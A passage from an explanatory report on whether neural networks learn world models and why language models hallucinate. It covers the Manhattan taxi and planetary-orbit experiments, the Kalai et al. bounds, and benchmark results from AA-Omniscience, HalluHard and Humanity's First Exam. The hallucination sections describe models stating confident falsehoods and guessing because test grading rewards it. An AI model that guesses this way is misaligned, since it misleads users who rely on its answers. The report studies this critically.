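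The random-walk network did much better, most likely because its training routes through the city were far more varied. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and one trained on random games did well. Skilled players' games and taxi drivers' routes rarely show what happens after a bad move or a wrong turn. Much of what people write has the same gap, since it mostly records what sensible people did.

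Even the random-walk network produced a strange map. An algorithm reconstructed the streets implied by 6,400 of its routes, following the real map wherever it could. Some of the resulting streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

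They also gave general language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. Another test checked whether a model judged further clues the same way after different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21. GPT-4 is well out of date, so this is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do.

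### The correct map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of Manhattan in the internal activity of the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of the junctions they tested, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least nine times in ten. Given a position and a turn, a probe found the correct next junction 89 percent of the time, even for junctions left out of its training. The network also encoded the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees.

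An intervention showed that the network uses this map. The researchers changed the encoded position to a different junction, one move from the destination, and the network's next turn was correct from that junction in 93 percent of 200 cases. When they inserted a random junction, the figure was 8 percent.

The impossible streets appeared because the network mistook its position. It stores more than 4,500 junctions as overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the current junction is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network gives a turn that is legal at that other junction. A tourist with a perfect map can make the same kind of error by mistaking one square for another. These errors were most common late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination,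 while test rides typically started 32 moves away.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the score for treating the same place consistently rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

This answers only part of the 2024 result. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the researchers could read position this reliably for only 13 and 17 percent of junctions, so most of the map does seem to be missing. Even with the correction, the random-walk network's score is far from perfect, so even if its map is correct, the network can't use it reliably enough to be much help to a passenger.

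The original network, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, did worse than one with 88 million. When three in four turns were forced, the larger network reached its destination 63.1 percent of the time and the smaller one 77.5 percent. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that adding layers helped considerably, while making them wider hardly helped. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. According to Beckmann and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of the street probe from 82 to 95 percent, but success on detours by only one percentage point.

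### Good orbits and the wrong forces

The orbit experiment asked for a law where the taxi experiment had asked for a map. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

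They then trained the network a little further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. With so few examples, a learner has to rely on what it learned before, so a network that contained Newton's law should have done this well. Its predictions were poor, even for the planets of our own solar system. In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

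The researchers also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models from 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number attached to ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), for example, the number was about 0.00002908. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 26.06² + 7.01² or about 728, gives 0.0212. Another position in the example gives the same product. Anyone who tries an inverse-square law can therefore calculate all the missing numbers by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

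Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three can state Newton's law when asked. Evidently a model can state a law without recognising where it applies. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a current model that could run code to try out simple formulas would probably do much better.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the small network's failure to its tokens. In the 2025 experiment, each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions are close together, and it did so only roughly. A probe accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly work out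 a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the inputs, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better, but at first they learned Kepler's ellipses and not Newton's force. The researchers then limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law needs only the two latest positions:

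next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration points towards the sun and depends only on the current position and the sun's mass. A probe accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the force when the network could use only two positions, and about 90 percent when it could use 100. With 100 positions, however, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

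The network given more positions also made more accurate predictions. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that predicting well means understanding the reality behind the data, because the better predictor contained less of the law. The ellipse describes the orbit correctly, but like Mitchell's orrery, it would no longer fit if the sun's mass changed. Liu and colleagues expect only the network that learned the force to remain accurate after such changes, though they did not test this. They also chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and researchers would not have that knowledge for an undiscovered law.

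### Language models as simulators of text environments

The taxi and orbit networks were trained from scratch on a single task, so their failures may not carry over to large language models, which start with a great deal of general knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on five text environments. In a household environment, for example, an agent might type "open the drawer", and the software replies with what is inside. The language model had to predict this reply in the software's place. In every environment except tool calls, it also had to keep its replies consistent over many steps.

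The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 40,000 to 160,000 recorded examples per environment. The table compares the fine-tuned model with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only three examples in its prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Success carried over to the real environment |
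|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventure games | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 67% |
| Calls to software tools | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The last column shows results for longer sequences. An agent carried out a task in the fine-tuned model's simulation, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real environment. A score of 100 percent would mean these actions succeeded as often as the agent did when it worked in the real environment from the start. The adventure games scored well despite their low exact-match rates, because different wordings can describe the same situation.

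This is good evidence that a language model can track a changing situation over many steps. In the household environment, it also handled new layouts and types of room. But for the household and science tasks, the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. These environments also follow fixed rules, and the model had tens of thousands of examples of each. The shop was harder because the model had to invent search results without information about what was in stock. When the simulation started from real search results, the score for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56 percent to nearly 100.

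As with the taxis, the variety of the training data mattered. The recorded examples came from GPT-4o, and the simulation was often less reliable for weaker agents, which made moves that GPT-4o rarely made. A smaller experiment on the science tasks used recordings from four agents. The score for GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent that was not one of the four, rose from 49 to 81 percent.

An imperfect simulation can still be useful. In the shop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone. When agents simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the predicted result was good, all seven succeeded more often, most by a few percentage points. Language models can also write a program that runs the simulation instead of simulating it themselves. Researchers have tested this approach on block towers.

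### Whether prediction can lead to new axioms

Even a network that contained Newton's law would only have recovered something people already knew. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) cites the orbit experiment in arguing more broadly that language models cannot come up with the basic assumptions of a new theory. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses three kinds of reasoning described by the philosopher Charles Peirce: induction, which finds a general rule in many observations; deduction, which works out what follows from a rule; and abduction, which proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

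Zahavy's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity matched almost every observation. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might have kept Vulcan as the explanation. Deduction would not have helped either, because it starts from axioms and cannot produce new ones. Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at the theory by imagining physical situations, and that AI will need multimodal world models to do something similar.

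The example shows that fitting the astronomical data would not have been enough, but language models also learn from what scientists write. Zahavy says Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's force acting at a distance and Maxwell's electromagnetic fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find that conflict in the literature, and that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. One historical case is weak evidence that language models are "structurally incapable" of choosing those assumptions in the first place.

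The AI mathematics of 2026 supports part of the argument and weakens another. The results OpenAI released in October are impressive deduction, which Zahavy had expected. People chose the problems, and the proofs start from axioms that mathematicians already accept. A proof checked in Lean can't introduce new foundations unnoticed.

The disproof in December of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is harder to fit into Zahavy's scheme. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, so disproving it meant showing that an exception exists. Zahavy defines abduction to include working back from a rule and a result to a case that would produce the result, and searching for an exception looks much like that. His claim that language models have no mechanism for abduction therefore seems too broad.

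The narrower claim, that language models cannot propose new axioms for physics, remains untested. Mathematicians can check a proposed exception against existing definitions, whereas much of the evidence for general relativity came only after Einstein had finished the theory. A direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable. This test wouldn't work on today's models, because their training data includes Einstein's answer.

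## Why language models state falsehoods, and how often

Llama 2 could place countries on a map far more accurately than it could place schools in Queens. When someone asks such a model for a school's address, it often gives a plausible but wrong one instead of responding "I don't know." Researchers call this a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

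The researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, argue that pre-training makes such errors likely even if the training text contains no mistakes. They say later training fails to remove the errors because guessing improves scores on the tests that developers care about.

### Telling true statements from false ones

The first step connects writing to judging. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, so writing is at least as hard as judging. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing the judge on a collection that is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. They prove that

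error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the judging error is the share of the test collection that the model misjudges. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of real text that it accepts.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, and a well-trained model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is mistaken only on the true half of the test, so its judging error is ½. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is almost exactly how often a random date is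 wrong.

In the proof, the model gives every false statement that the judge accepts a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge accepts a tenth of the false statements, the model must therefore produce them at least a tenth of the time. If the judge also rejects a tenth of real text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output must be rejected statements, and nearly all of those are false because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The model's total error rate is then about two tenths. The judging error is the average of the judge's two error rates, or one tenth, which is why the formula doubles it.

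The result applies to any system that fits probabilities to data, whether or not it predicts one token at a time or works with text. Training a language model on images as well would therefore not avoid it.

A model can misjudge whether a statement is true for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. Other facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out if they were missing from that text.

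### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the forerunner of the 2025 work, estimates how often a model will face a birthday that its training text left out. It uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Removing any one of those 200 million would leave nothing in the text about that person's birthday. This is true of one statement in five, so if the text continued, about one in five of the next birthday statements would concern someone whose birthday it had never given. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number gives an estimate of how many it never saw.

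For people it never saw, the model is wrong 364 times in 365, so its overall error rate on birthdays should be just under 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues extended the 2023 result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements whose subject appears only once, |E| is now the number of wrong dates per person, and N is the number of statements. With a billion statements, the minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, or about 19 percent for a calibrated model. With a million, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent, although the expected rate is still close to 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so nobody can raise this minimum by much.

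The bound rests on five assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- People ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it.
- The facts follow no pattern, so that one answer gives no clue to another.
- The model is calibrated, so that δ is small.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the first three assumptions fail, as they do in practice. The fourth limits the bound to certain facts. These exclude the first name of Anna Jónsdóttir's father, for example, because an Icelandic surname like hers usually means "Jón's daughter". The way to avoid hallucinations is to violate the fifth assumption.

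The 20 percent is only an illustration, and the bound gives no error rate for any actual model. Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical". The 2023 version also used an unusual definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that version is anything the source of the documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

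The bound also does little to explain invented citations, the best-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented court cases that they believed were real. The theory fits facts that may appear in a single post, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. But authors and indexes list publications repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to articles and books. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store all the titles along with everything else. The same explanation could apply to widely cited court cases.

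Training on more text may not help much with rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. A larger training set includes facts that the smaller one missed, but also new people and events that appear only once.

### Why a model that can abstain avoids the bound

Calibration can lead to falsehoods, even though this report counts it as part of fidelity. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 makes a mistake only when it picks one and states it as fact. "I don't know" would match its probabilities much better.

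A pre-trained model picks a date because it imitates its training text, and obituaries and biographies give dates but rarely say that a birth date is unknown. If the model declined to answer whenever a birthday was missing from its training text, it would make no errors in the example above. The bound would still hold, because δ would rise to at least 19 percent. The model would be better at answering questions, although it would be worse at predicting text.

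Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to handle questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "What is 3 + 8?", and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

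Further training can therefore reduce hallucinations by making a model less calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but it can also make the model overconfident. OpenAI's graphs show that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well after pre-training, and less well after reinforcement learning. In 2023, Kalai and Vempala saw this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. In a later talk, Vempala attributed it to training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Both explanations can be true, since a model can lose calibration by answering too rarely or by sounding too sure. One multiple-choice test of one model cannot show which effect is larger.

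### How grading rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose such a test asks a model for 3,650 birthdays it has never seen. If the model guesses every time, it will get about 10 right and state about 3,640 falsehoods. If it always answers "I don't know", it will score zero. Guessing earns the higher score, so a developer who trains models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

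Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests, covering science, mathematics, programming and general instructions. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that a few special tests of hallucination cannot do much to reduce it while nearly all the main tests reward guessing.

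They propose a penalty that depends on a confidence level t, which each question would state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2.) At 80 percent confidence, a model should answer because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent, it should decline because its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. At exactly 75 percent, answering and declining have the same expected score.

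Some school exams have long worked in a similar way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating t in the question matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A guess with a 50 percent chance of being right may be good enough for a pub quiz, but not for a pharmacist checking a dose. If the question states t, a single model could in principle do well in both cases.

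The proposal has made some progress. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong tests, from its headline index. It added a test that penalises wrong answers, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists that test among the index's nine tests.

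### The claim that every computable model must hallucinate

The popular belief that hallucinations can't be stopped comes partly from a separate, broader result. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that any model a computer can run will hallucinate on some questions, whatever its design or training data. They used diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

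If we number all models and all questions, we can define the correct answer to each question as the opposite of what the model with the same number answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is now wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. If answers can be longer than yes or no, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

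The proof is sound, but it is little help in explaining real errors, because it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models, and real facts such as Kalai's birthday are not chosen that way. It shows that no model can be right in every mathematically possible world, but does not rule out a model that is right about ours. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and acknowledges that the argument needs a ground truth from outside the list of models.

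Xu and colleagues also name specific tasks that no fast program can complete, such as listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 50, there are more than a quadrillion strings. But this limit applies to every computer, and a model could reply that the list is too long.

Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. Their work also does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which include questions about birthdays and court cases.

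The theorem also doesn't establish how often the errors occur. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that even though a model must hallucinate on infinitely many questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long the questions will be. They conclude that developers should blame the data or the algorithm for hallucinations that cause trouble in practice. That is probably right, but the necessary data isn't always available. For example, no training set will include a birthday that nobody wrote down.

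### How often models guess when they don't know

Artificial Analysis launched its test of knowledge and hallucination, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. A language model wrote them from reliable sources and people reviewed them, according to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. The test reports three figures:

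- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did *not* answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals.
- **Net score** adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the penalty for t = 0.5, so a model should answer if it is more than 50 percent sure.

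The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its hallucination rate is 80 percent, though it gave false answers to only 8 percent of all the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones at the benchmark's launch. Even the best net scores were only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Claude 4.1 Opus took the lead because its hallucination rate was 48 percent, which was low for the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at under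 30 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, yet their hallucination rates were more than three times as high as Haiku's.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best net score is now 67, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved it at its highest reasoning setting and also had the highest accuracy, 79 percent. Memorisation of the published questions is unlikely to explain these gains, because the company found nearly identical net scores on public and private questions across 86 models.

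Fable 5.2 still guesses often. Its accuracy of 79 percent and net score of 67 imply that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and leaves about 9 without a full answer, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57 percent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon at high, have the lowest rate, 4 percent. The rate therefore differs by a factor of about fourteen among leading models from the same autumn.

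Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate came with limited accuracy. Its net score at that setting was no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8 percent, though its name suggests that it is hundreds of times smaller than the leading models. A model can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

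Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table compares Fable 5.2's approximate results with those of an imaginary cautious model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the rest.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
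| 3 | 75% | 43 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 42 |

Fable 5.2 leads by a wide margin when answers are marked only right or wrong, but not when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3. It might decline more questions if the instructions stated a heavy penalty, but the published figures do not show whether it would. Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure this ability to adjust to a stated penalty.

### Longer conversations with citations

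AA-Omniscience tests short answers, but people often want an explanation and then ask follow-up questions about it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such conversations, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim.

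An automatic judge picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, a whole answer counted as a hallucination if it used a package or function that did not exist. The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models the researchers tested both with and without web search.

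| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates, including the 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, count true claims with the wrong citation as well as false claims. The questions on research also deliberately included rarely cited papers. In a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with people 88 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The models tested are about a year old.

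Hallucination rates are far lower on easier material. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models, without search, got down to about 1 percent on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 65 percent on HalluHard. No single rate therefore describes how often a model hallucinates, because the subject and the kind of question can matter more than the choice of model.

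Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. Outside programming, error rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. A model predicts its next words from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. In programming, the error rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower and gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

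Without search, the leading models were much closer together here than on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro's average was 62 percent, only eight points above GPT-5.2 Thinking's. One likely reason is that models seldom decline to answer when asked for a long explanation. When Fan and colleagues switched to short questions, the models declined much more often.

### What search, reasoning and abstention fix

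Search helps most with published facts that the model has not stored. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 percent correctly. About 3 percent of the test's own answers are wrong, so there is little room for improvement. Search also prevents many invented references. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 39 to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

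Language models find the right source more easily than they report it correctly. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 52 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims about research and 30 percent of Claude's. Some of these errors occurred because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT also cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, whose text is easier to access. Better software for reading documents should remove some of these errors.

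A model also has to know enough to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess.

Reasoning helps when the model already has the information and must work something out, as with the letters in DEEPSEEK. It can also make a model more careful with facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. On HalluHard's legal questions, a low level of reasoning cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46 to 29 percent. The rate was 34 percent at the medium level and 26 percent at the high one, so more reasoning did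 not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 percent at every level, and reasoning made no real difference to DeepSeek's model. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

Training a model to abstain adds no knowledge. It makes the model decline questions it would have answered falsely, along with some it would have answered correctly. Abstaining also depends on the model detecting gaps in its knowledge, which a model that gives inconsistent answers even to easy questions will not always do. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were better at declining the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing about an invented painting, but may contain just enough about a real painting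 from a local gallery to make a guess seem worthwhile. GPT-5.2 declined many more of the obscure questions when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend.

Search can catch errors like the lawyers' invented cases, because a search for the case would probably have found nothing. It is harder to catch a model citing a real case for something the court never decided. On HalluHard's legal questions, about a third of the claims still failed the judge's check with search switched on, and somebody has to read the court's judgment to catch those.

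## How reliably the best models answer simple questions

Errors about obscure court cases are understandable because few people write about those cases, but that doesn't explain errors on questions that most people can answer at a glance. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test made up of such questions. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions for experts.

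*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gets an easy problem right every time, whereas most tests measure whether it can solve a problem at all. One picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. Requiring a correct answer every time is a strict version of the consistency test for fidelity, since a model that counts four mugs on one attempt and five on the next has no stable representation of the scene.

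### How DeepMind chose the questions

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Images accompany the text in 79 families, and the other 57 use text alone. The questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule. DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

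The researchers drew up a list of skills from model mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit, then wrote new seed questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried each question four times in May and June 2026, and the researchers kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

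Because of this filter, the exam can't show how often models fail on simple questions in general. If only one simple question in ten passed the filter, and models never failed on the other nine, a model that got 2 percent of the exam wrong would get only 0.2 percent of all simple questions wrong.

Some questions probably also got into the exam by chance. If all five models answer a question correctly 99 percent of the time, the probability of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The exam is therefore better for comparing models and finding their weak spots than for estimating how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

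### Solving a family once and solving it every time

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from late 2026. The top five answered between 96 and 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They solved every family of prompts at least once, but on average they solved only 85.8 percent of the families every time.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8 percent on single attempts and solving 92.4 percent of the families every time. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 80.5 percent of the families every time, and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7 percent. The weakest of the 18 models solved 18.6 percent every time, although it solved nearly all the families at least once.

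The top five models' family scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. At first sight, small independent errors explain these scores very well. A model with a 96 percent chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right about 85 percent of the time (0.96⁴). At 98 percent, it would get all four right about 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴).

The match is a coincidence, because a family involves more than four answers. According to Faisal, a model gets credit only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also mentions 16 correct answers in a row. If the errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, the expected scores would be much lower:

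| Correct on a single attempt | Four independent answers | Sixteen independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 91% | 70% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |

Astra solved 92 percent of the families every time, not the 70 percent expected if its errors were spread evenly, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. An error rate of 2.2 percent gives an average of 0.35 wrong answers per set of 16. Only 7.6 percent of the sets contain any wrong answers, so those sets must average 0.35/0.076, or between four and five, wrong answers each. Astra could be getting one variant wrong nearly every time, or each of four variants wrong a little over a quarter of the time.

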